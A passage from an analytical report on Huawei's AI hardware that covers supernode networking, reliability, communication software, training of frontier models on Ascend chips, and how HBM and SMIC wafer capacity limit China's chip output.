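A network this large needs programs that suit it. In *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, Liao (2026) proposes a general plan for them called nested BSP. BSP stands for bulk synchronous parallel, a way of organising parallel programs that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced. In each round, the processors work on their own data, exchange results, and wait at a barrier until all have finished.

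With a million processors, a single synchronisation barrier for the whole machine is slow, because every processor must wait for the slowest and most distant one. Liao proposes repeating the cycle of computing, exchanging data and waiting within nested groups. Chips in a rack might repeat this cycle many times before their rack exchanges data with others, and racks might do so many times before one hall of the data centre exchanges data with another. Within each group every unit is a peer, so any chip can start a transfer without going through a host processor.

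Large-scale training already works roughly like this, with tensor parallelism in the innermost groups and data parallelism across the widest. Engineers arrange these groups by hand. Liao wants the programming language and the hardware to represent them directly, so that engineers can move a group from one node to a whole supernode by changing a setting instead of rewriting the code.

The plan suits problems that programmers can split into smaller versions of the same problem, with little data exchanged between them. Matrix multiplication suits it well because doubling the side of a block requires eight times as much arithmetic but moves only four times as much data, so larger blocks need less communication per operation. Searching an irregular graph, where any point may connect to any other, doesn't suit the plan, and Liao advises keeping such work inside one supernode.

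The paper presents no benchmark results, and its argument weakens one of Xu's. If the widest groups exchange data least often, the links between distant racks can be fairly slow without delaying the work. Liao says data parallelism, the outermost layer, can span data halls for this reason. Faster long-distance links are then most useful for expert parallelism.

### From 384 chips to 256,000

Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Measured by TPP, each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, while the 910C has nearly 80%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller so that a larger share of them would be free of defects. But the 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and its links are two and a half times as fast, at 1 terabyte per second in each direction.

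At this size, Huawei can no longer connect every chip to every other at full speed. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy of 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in a supernode. The terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, but data for a distant chip has to share links with other traffic and may arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other at once, which outsiders would need to know to judge the design.

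Xu's comparison with Nvidia shows how much the Atlas 950 relies on its size to offset weaker chips. He said in 2025 that it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 in Nvidia's name counted dies, and each chip has two, so the Atlas 950 would have about 114 times as many chips. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips would therefore have about as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs.

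Huawei's executives have given slightly different accounts of the Atlas 950's progress. Global Times (2026) reports that the company said in September that the system had entered large-scale commercial use. Xu told reporters at the same event that the training version was still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year.

Huawei originally planned a supernode of 15,488 chips for the following generation, the Ascend 960, but the one it unveiled in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, has 4,096. Each chip can do twice as many operations per second as a 950DT, so the Atlas 960E matches the Atlas 950's 8-bit total of about 8 quintillion operations per second with half as many chips. Huawei has brought the first of the Ascend 960 chips forward to early 2027.

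The Atlas 960E also uses near-packaged optics, which converts between electrical signals and light in a module about 5 centimetres from the processor. Conventional transceivers plug in at the edge of a circuit board, so signals first travel some distance through copper, and many transceivers contain a power-hungry chip to clean up the signal. According to Huawei (2026), its Hi-ONE module needs no clean-up chip, which cuts power by about 66% and delay by about 90%. The module also has a built-in laser.

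A more radical design, co-packaged optics, converts between electrical and optical signals within about 5 millimetres of the processor, in the same package. Xu said that Huawei's approach costs nearly 40% less, and that the owner doesn't have to throw away the AI chip when an optical module fails.

Several supernodes form a cluster. Huawei is deploying and testing one with 256,000 chips, which Liao calls a single computer. He told reporters that its size suits models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, which he expects six or seven Chinese labs to train within two years.

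### What 256,000 Ascend chips amount to

Suppose that all the chips in this cluster are 950DTs. Each performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so the cluster has the peak arithmetic of

$$256{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 129{,}000$$

H100s. It would also use up most of the 320,000 or so 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei can make in 2026.

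Xu said in September 2025 that a planned cluster of more than 520,000 950DTs would have 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus, the American cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which he said was then the largest in the world. That implies that Colossus had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster under test is about half the size of the planned one, so it has a little under two thirds of the power that Colossus had a year earlier.

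American companies have built larger clusters since then, mainly by installing Blackwell chips. A cluster of 200,000 B300s, for example, would have the computing power of around 460,000 H100s at 8 or 16 bits, about three and a half times that of Huawei's cluster. A cluster like Huawei's could still train a very large model, but training would take longer, or leave less computing power for experiments, than at a leading American lab.

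### Electricity

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon rather than power, because since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. A rough calculation supports them. Nvidia racks that matched the arithmetic of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 would need about 228 kilowatts, 332 kilowatts less than Huawei's system. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that extra power would cost about $230,000 a year. At the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, 384 chips would cost $7.7 million, so the extra electricity each year would cost about 3% as much as the chips.

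Supplying enough power to a single site is harder than supplying it across a country. If the 256,000-chip cluster draws as much power per chip as CloudMatrix384, it needs about 370 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. Liao said that the power supply to a single campus was one reason for choosing a cluster of about this size. Using more power also requires more cooling, and Huawei spreads out its racks, which takes more floor space.

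### Failures

A bigger machine breaks down more often because it has more parts. If each of *n* identical parts runs for an average of *M* hours before failing, the machine's first failure comes after about *M*/*n* hours. Suppose a transceiver lasts a million hours on average, which is more than a century. In a machine with 6,912 transceivers, one would fail about every six days, and in a machine with 48,000, about every 21 hours.

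Xu says that UnifiedBus detects faults in about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another path without interrupting programs, and that Huawei has made its optical links 100 times as reliable as before. Using fewer parts also improves reliability. ServerNews' *Huawei представила ИИ-систему Atlas 960E SuperPoD на базе UnifiedBus и NPO* reports that 5,500 Hi-ONE modules replace 48,000 ordinary ones in the Atlas 960E, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs between failures. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) puts the number of modules replaced at 40,000, but 48,000 fits the modules' stated capacity better.

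Huawei claims 99.8% availability for this supernode, which leaves about 17 hours of downtime a year. That is good for one machine and less good for a cluster. It would take about 63 such supernodes to hold 256,000 chips. If they failed independently, all of them would be working at the same moment only

$$0.998^{63} \approx 88\%$$

of the time. Operators can keep spare supernodes or let training continue without the broken one, so they wouldn't lose the full 12%, but the spares are more chips that Huawei has to make.

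Assembly is another risk. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip racks, and the Atlas 950 has more than 100 times as many chips. But Huawei has some experience, since it has deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems.

### Software

Hu and colleagues found that Huawei's standard communication software wasted much of the network's benefit. Each 910C die has 48 vector cores, which handle most of the work other than matrix multiplication, and moving data at 95% of the network's top speed occupied 24 of them. DeepSeek used about 15% of an H800's processing units for the same purpose, but the units aren't directly comparable because the 910C has separate circuits for matrix multiplication.

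Overlapping communication with computation is less effective when the two compete for a chip's resources. When Hu's team trained a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 256 chips, the standard communication software slowed the computation running alongside it by 25%, partly because needless copying of data used up memory bandwidth. Software that sent data directly from where the program had stored it reduced the slowdown to 13%.

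StrataCL, the researchers' own system, removes the copies and moves most transfers to a separate circuit on the chip. The transfers take about 9% longer this way, but the change frees more than 95% of the cores that would otherwise carry them out. The system also divides the work according to how far each message has to travel, so that a few cores don't finish long after the rest. Training ran up to 1.4 times as fast with StrataCL as with the standard software, and a smaller DeepSeek model served 1.9 times as many requests.

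Gains that large, more than a year after Huawei began delivering the hardware, suggest that its early customers got much less from their supernodes than the peak figures implied, and that the problem can be fixed. The tests used at most two thirds of one CloudMatrix384, so they don't show how well the software would manage the more uneven network of an Atlas 950. Liao told reporters that the gap with Nvidia's software had narrowed greatly in 18 months, but Epoch AI still considers Huawei's software years behind.

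### Whether a network can add arithmetic

McGuire argued that a better network can raise only a chip's utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%. At 8-bit precision, a B300 has about 4.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT. Even if a perfect network kept the 950DT fully busy, it would do less arithmetic than a B300 running above 22% of its peak. DeepSeek reached 39% of 16-bit peak using H800s with slowed links, and Nvidia's newest racks have much faster links.

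CloudMatrix384 may also have little to gain from a faster network. In a test with two nodes, Hu and colleagues measured about 250 gigabytes per second per chip for expert traffic. By DeepSeek's rule for V4, that is enough to hide communication behind computation on a chip performing up to about 1,540 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the 910C's 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion. For this kind of traffic, the network already roughly keeps up with the chips, so only stronger chips or more of them would speed up the work.

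Huang's claim about linking more chips is stronger for memory. V3's experts hold nearly all of its 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, eight chips would each have to store more than 80 gigabytes, most of the 128 gigabytes on a 910C. Spread over 160 chips, the experts take up only about 4 gigabytes on each. The freed memory can hold the caches of many more users, and each chip has fewer parameters to read for every token. In decode, a large supernode can therefore get far more out of each chip than separate nodes of eight would, though a slow network would cancel much of this gain.

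A good network also lets more chips work usefully on one model, but it doesn't give the country any more chips. Nvidia can enlarge its networks too, and plans a system for 2028 that joins 576 chips.

Huawei's supernodes are another reason for the United States not to rely on a cap on link speed. Such a cap affects the chips Nvidia sells to China, but Huawei designs its own links and is already strong at networking.

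## Whether leading models can be trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips already run strong models for large numbers of users. Training is harder, and there is less evidence that Chinese chips can do it for leading models. Huawei has pre-trained large models on its own Ascend chips, but by early December 2026 apparently no lab had published a detailed account of pre-training a model about as good as the world's best wholly on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the first.

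### Why training is the harder test

To answer users, chips only have to run a model forwards. An operator can run many separate copies of the model, so if one group of chips crashes, the others keep working. Decode, the stage that generates the answer, also depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips are less far behind.

Post-training adds the backward pass, so the chips also have to hold gradients and running averages. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which fit on 13 Ascend 910Cs at 8 bits each. Training all of them takes about 16 bytes per parameter, by the rule behind *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*'s figures, or about 200 chips before any text is processed. Errors also matter more, because a wrong result changes the model instead of spoiling just one answer. The runs can be short, though. DeepSeek used only about 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, roughly 0.2%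 of what pre-training took. Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning need far more.

Pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic, which is Huawei's weak point. It also requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, and one broken chip can stop all the others. If each 16-chip machine had one fault a month, a run on 6,000 chips would be interrupted about every two hours.

### Running finished models

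In August 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 300 billion parameters. It served the model entirely on Chinese chips, using more than 100,000 of them, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu said the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips, but didn't confirm which company's chips it had used.

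In December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950s, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts decode at about 6,800 tokens per second per chip, roughly 30% of what a Blackwell chip produces at the same speed for each user. An earlier version of the software reached 2,469. In prefill, the Ascend chip processes 26,030 tokens per second and the Blackwell chip 77,740.

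That is a good result for a chip with less than a quarter of Blackwell's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Pre-training resembles prefill more than decode. Judging by the prefill figures, then, a lab would need about three 950DTs to replace one Blackwell chip in training, if its training software became as good as DeepSeek's software for serving users.

### Post-training V4-Pro

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that a team including Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Its source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, although adjusting only a small part of them would have taken less compute.

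This shows that Ascend chips can hold a model of that size and run the backward pass through it. Feng gives no figures for utilisation, running time or the amount of text, and doesn't say whether the model improved. Feng doesn't name DeepSeek as a partner. Because DeepSeek gives its models away, another team could start from a finished one and skip the most expensive stage.

### Huawei's Pangu models

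Pre-training on Chinese chips used to be rare. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, from the speech-recognition company iFlytek, in January 2024.

The fullest published figures are for Huawei's own models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by the company's Pangu team, describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for V3.

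The team reports utilisation of over 50%, compared with Meta's 38 to 43% for Llama 3. To get there, it cut the time that chips sat idle in the pipeline from 30% to 7%. It also had to stop loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error that can do lasting damage. The team attributes these to the model's depth of 94 layers rather than to the chips, and eliminated them by rescaling each layer's outputs and starting from smaller parameters.

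Dense models are easier to train on these chips because they have no experts and so no expert traffic. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the same team a month later, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of which are used for each token. The engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited the Ascend 910B. The design they chose resembles DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, but represents each token with a slightly longer list of numbers. They then trained the model on about 6,000 chips.

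At first utilisation was only 18.9%. The team raised it to 30.0% in four steps:

- Recomputing some intermediate results, and moving others to the main processor's memory, made training about 16% faster.
- Overlapping communication with computing added 11%.
- Changes to the main processors, which had been too slow in sending the chips their instructions, added 16%.
- Merging small operations into larger ones added 6%.

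Better overlap therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the total gain. Much of the lost time came from chips waiting for instructions or doing avoidable work, which are problems with software more than with the links.

Huawei's 30% also looks better than the speed of the run. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which can be set beside V3's training:

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
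|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 6,000 Ascend | 2,048 H800 |
| Parameters used per token | 39 billion | 37 billion |
| Published utilisation | 30% | 39% |
| Tokens per second per chip | about 243 | 1,540 |
| Days needed for 14.8 trillion tokens | 117 | 54 |

Each H800 did the work of more than six Ascend chips, but its peak speed at 16 bits is only 2.6 times the 376 trillion operations per second that Blablová and Rahman give for a 910B. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers explains some of the remaining difference, and better software probably explains much of it.

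By the rule of six operations per parameter, each Ascend chip averaged

$$\frac{6 \times (39 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.46 \times 10^{6})}{6{,}000} \approx 57 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, or 15% of the 910B's peak. The same rule gives 35% for V3. Attention accounts for part of the difference between 15% and Huawei's 30%, and the rest presumably comes from how Huawei counts operations or which peak it divides by. Such choices vary a good deal. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which tests training on a Huawei supernode, counts attention only between each token and the ones up to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out altogether.

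The Beam report also shows that utilisation can be low on Nvidia chips. Beam's developers reached only 21% of the B300's 16-bit peak in pre-training. That is still about 470 trillion operations per second per chip, eight times what each Ascend chip achieved in training Pangu.

On Huawei's own tests, Pangu Ultra MoE was about level with DeepSeek-R1, which had come out four months earlier. It scored 75.3% to R1's 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 64.3% to R1's 65.9% on a coding benchmark. If those scores are right, Ascend chips could produce a model close to the best Chinese ones of early 2025, though it took many more chips. The team that trained the model works for Huawei, which sells the chips, so its success is weaker evidence of how other labs would fare.

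### Zhipu's image model

One example comes from Zhipu, which doesn't sell chips. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, a model that makes pictures from text. Zhipu trained it entirely on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, using MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the usual American software for building models, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026).

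In *Refining Words in Pictures*, GLM-Image scored 95.2% on the English part of one benchmark, compared with 95.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image and 98.9% for the leader. So a company other than Huawei has completed a useful model on Ascend chips. But an image generator is weak evidence about training leading language models, which need much more computing power.

Zhipu now has the capacity for larger training runs. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that in July the company finished a data centre of about a gigawatt that uses only Chinese AI chips. That figure doesn't show how much of the capacity will be used for training.

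### DeepSeek's attempts

DeepSeek matters most here because it has the engineers to get unusual hardware working and publishes much of what they do. In mid-2025 it was rumoured to have trained R2, the expected successor to R1, on Ascend 910Bs. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Ascend chips but failed to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips suffered from instability, slower links and inferior software.

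That report is hard to reconcile with the Pangu papers unless the results differed because of who did the work. Huawei's team chose a model to fit the chip and could get help from the people who wrote the chip's software. DeepSeek would have started with its own designs and with code it had tuned for Nvidia chips down to individual instructions. A failed run under those conditions suggests that moving to Ascend took a lot of engineering work in 2025, not that the chips couldn't train a large model.

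When DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times. That could mean anything from a few tests to most of post-training. Later coverage suggests it didn't include most of pre-training. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model pre-trained on Huawei's Ascend chips from the start.

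Reports differ on when DeepSeek would start training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, wrote that DeepSeek planned to do so, according to *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gave the date as 2027 and described the Ascend 950 as the core hardware. Later in November the Wall Street Journal, in an article also carried by the Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips.

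Both accounts could be right. A lab tests its code and trains small versions for months before the main run, and people may call any of this work "training". Huawei doesn't expect to supply the 950DT in large numbers until around the end of 2026, which makes a full-scale run on that chip in November less likely. The Journal's sources did say DeepSeek had limited its chatbot since mid-November to give training priority, which would fit a large run, but they didn't say this training was on Ascend. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of it.

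### CUDA, CANN and faults

Programs for AI chips consist largely of kernels, small routines that each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA, which dates from 2007, includes large libraries of fast kernels and tools for writing new ones. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2019. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, so they may hardly notice CUDA until they move to a chip on which a kernel is missing, slow or wrong.

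Blablová and Rahman report that developers often found CANN unstable and badly documented. Huawei sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek convert their training code. Many Chinese teams settled on using Ascend for inference and saving their Nvidia chips for training.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to correct Huawei's version of a popular serving program in twelve places before both worked. One error merged data streams that should have stayed separate as they passed between pipeline stages, which made the output wrong without causing a crash. The error appeared only with more than one stage, a case the software's developers had apparently not tested.

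Other faults occurred in Huawei's compiled kernels. Under sustained load, a kernel sometimes tried to read an address outside the chip's memory, which crashed the program. Yu couldn't find the cause from the error codes, so a second program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Yu also turned off several features that would have made the model faster, because they caused errors or crashes.

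Yu tested inference on one machine, and training uses different software on top of CANN. But both kinds of fault would do more harm in training. A silent error could damage the parameters for days before anyone noticed, and each crash sends the whole cluster back to its last saved state. Even on Nvidia's chips, slow steps after restarts reduced Beam's average utilisation from 21% to 18%, a loss of about a seventh, not counting the time the cluster was down.

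### Whether the software gap has shrunk

Huawei's executives say training on its chips has become easier. In September 2026 Xu told reporters that tests of training on the 950DT had gone quite well, and that he expected many models to train on it from 2027, according to 凤凰网. Liao admitted that software had been a huge obstacle two years earlier. He attributed the change to leading labs writing their own large kernels in newer programming languages, because PyTorch and ready-made CUDA kernels no longer give them enough speed. These labs have to do much of the work themselves whichever chip they use, so CUDA's libraries matter less to them.

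DeepSeek's recent work supports him. TecnoAndroid reports that the lab now writes kernels in TileLang, a language that a chipmaker has to adapt to its hardware only once. DeepSeek has also built Ascend versions of its main libraries, including DeepEP. The better serving speeds show that this works for inference, and training can use some of the same code.

AI may shrink the gap further by writing the software. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built a separate training program for each of seven combinations of model and chip, some on Nvidia's H100 and some on the Ascend 910. The agents had to reproduce the results of an established program bit for bit before they could change the calculation to make it faster. All seven programs outperformed the originals, by 4.7 to 33.2%, including those that replaced Huawei's MindSpeed. In the long training runs that checked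 for errors, the models had at most a billion parameters, so the method hasn't yet been tested against the faults that come with thousands of chips. The method also speeds up Nvidia's chips, but CUDA's advantage consists largely of code that people spent years writing, and that advantage shrinks if agents can write such code cheaply.

The Journal reported in November 2026, however, that China's top labs had continued to rely on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially for the intensive early stage of training, despite the government's push for domestic chips. Many rented Nvidia chips abroad. This is good evidence that Nvidia was still the cheaper or safer choice, but weaker evidence about the newest Ascend chips, because few labs had been able to buy them in quantity.

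### What would count as proof

A convincing case would be a model that outside testers place near the frontier at release and whose developer pre-trained it entirely on Chinese chips. The developer would need to publish the number of chips, the number of tokens and the length of the run. These give the training speed per chip, which is harder to inflate than utilisation. A utilisation figure would also help if the developer stated how it counted operations and what peak speed it used. So would a record of how often the run stopped, how much time it lost and whether engineers had to repeat parts of it.

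Pangu Ultra MoE comes closest so far to showing that a leading model can be trained on Chinese chips. Its training speed and chip count are public, but the benchmark results are Huawei's own, and the model matched a Chinese rival rather than the best in the world. DeepSeek's V5 could be a better test, since DeepSeek has no chips to sell and published most of these figures for V3. A strong V5 trained mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips would show that software no longer prevents a first-rate lab from using them. A weak or late V5 would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be the quality or number of chips, the software or the model's design.

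## Whether the supply of chips and memory sets a ceiling

If DeepSeek trains a strong V5 on Ascend chips, other labs will want to do the same, and Huawei may not have enough chips to sell them. US controls reduce both factors in McGuire's formula, the number of chips and the power of each. Without EUV lithography machines, SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly as Taiwan's TSMC, so each chip does less. SMIC also loses more of the dies printed on each wafer, or disc of silicon, so it makes fewer chips. Controls on HBM limit how many chips Huawei can finish and how quickly each one reads its memory.

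### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI considers memory the scarcest part, so it estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could supply.

Half of these chips need no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already produces LPDDR in large quantities.

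Another group of chips uses HBM from the stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese firms built up before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei used in earlier chips, and allows for a fifth of the chips failing in packaging. That leaves enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei also used HBM smuggled in during 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. The rest of the year's chips are 950DTs, which need newer HBM, either smuggled or made by CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC.

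| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The last column compares peak speeds, at 8 bits for the 950s and at 16 bits for the 910C. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of that, and at most 6% within the estimate's uncertainty range. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average nearly seven times as powerful.

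The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain part of the estimate. Two distributors of Samsung's products have allegedly sold HBM to China, and Epoch AI estimates that amount by converting their unusually high revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but without any smuggled memory, Huawei's share would only fall from 3.8% to about 3.1%. Some of the 950DTs may also slip into 2027, since Xu expects large-scale supply only around the end of the year.

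### From 2026 to 2030

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI bases its main projection for later years on Chinese HBM alone. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, rising to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then adds a tenth as much for XMC, allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

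Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The projection leaves out chips like the 950PR, which account for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 and may not need foreign memory. The 1% is therefore better read as an estimate of what Chinese HBM can support than as a forecast of Huawei's total output.

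Epoch AI also splits the gap into Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9.1 \approx 100$$

The gap in memory shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, while the gap in chips more than triples as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. By 2028, the two gaps are about the same size. Huawei's output compares better when measured by memory bandwidth, rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

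This split explains a case that might otherwise look surprising. Suppose that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers. Epoch AI prices that at over $40 billion and calls it implausible. Huawei would then have eleven times its domestic supply, about as much usable HBM as Nvidia, but it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power. Its chips would do about a ninth as much arithmetic for each gigabyte. (It would have about a third of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users.)

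Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is only a rough calculation with optimistic inputs. If China devoted 600,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be 12 to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028, but more than half of what it makes in 2026. If the calculation is right, the limit on Chinese supply rises steeply by the end of the decade, and Huawei stays far behind mainly because Nvidia keeps growing too.

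### How the other estimates compare

McGuire's December 2025 forecast has a central case and a high case. The central case is based on published estimates of Huawei's production and continued growth, and the high case doubles those numbers. In the high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

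Huawei seems to have made more chips than in McGuire's central case. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025, the number McGuire had used as a deliberately generous assumption. Epoch's figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between his central and high cases. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output hardly changes it.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They expected Huawei's output to fall that year, and to stay below a million chips unless it got more foreign HBM. Their figure for Chinese HBM is close to the 240,000 chips in the table, but the two aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer numbers. Huawei's total now looks likely to be about five times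 what they predicted from domestic HBM alone. The difference comes from leftover and smuggled HBM and, above all, from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for reinforcement learning and for serving leading models on a large scale.

### Whether memory or logic runs out first

HBM is hard to make because of the stacking. A manufacturer drills tiny vertical channels through eight or more memory dies, fills them with metal and joins the dies so precisely that every connection works. The dies themselves don't need the most advanced lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. This is one reason to expect China to catch up sooner in memory than in processors.

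Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and that Huawei wouldn't say who made the HBM it was shipping. In October 2026, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, its newest type, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. CXMT planned to start limited production anyway because Chinese chip designers were so short of HBM.

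Processor dies may be scarce too. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's production lines limit China's supply of AI chips more immediately than China's ability to design them does. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC was raising prices and using 93.7% of its capacity, though that figure covers all its factories, not just the advanced ones.

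Estimates of advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

Either estimate would cover Huawei's current needs. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the 950's size, roughly 400 square millimetres each. If 35% of the dies work, each chip uses two, and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, then 1.07 million Ascend 950s take about 4,400 wafers a month. That is 7% of the higher estimate and 22% of the lower one. SMIC also makes tens of millions of phone chips a year and serves the other AI chip designers, so the rest isn't spare, but Huawei could give AI chips priority over phones if it had the memory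 to finish them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM.

HBM looks like the tighter limit for now, but if it became plentiful, SMIC's wafer capacity would be the tighter one. In the tenfold case for 2028, Huawei would need about 11 million Ascend 960s, each probably with twice as much silicon as a 950. At yields of 35 to 50%, making them would take roughly 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month, which is most of the capacity SMIC is trying to build.

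### Smaller dies and slower memory

A die fails if it has a serious defect, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres would have a yield of 18%, and the 950's smaller dies 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give more than three times as many working dies.

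A 950DT has less than two thirds of the 910C's computing power, so by these figures Huawei gets about twice as much computing power from each wafer, not three times as much. But it gets about 15% less computing power from each gigabyte of HBM, even in the 950DT version with the least memory. Smaller dies therefore save silicon but not HBM, which is the scarcest part.

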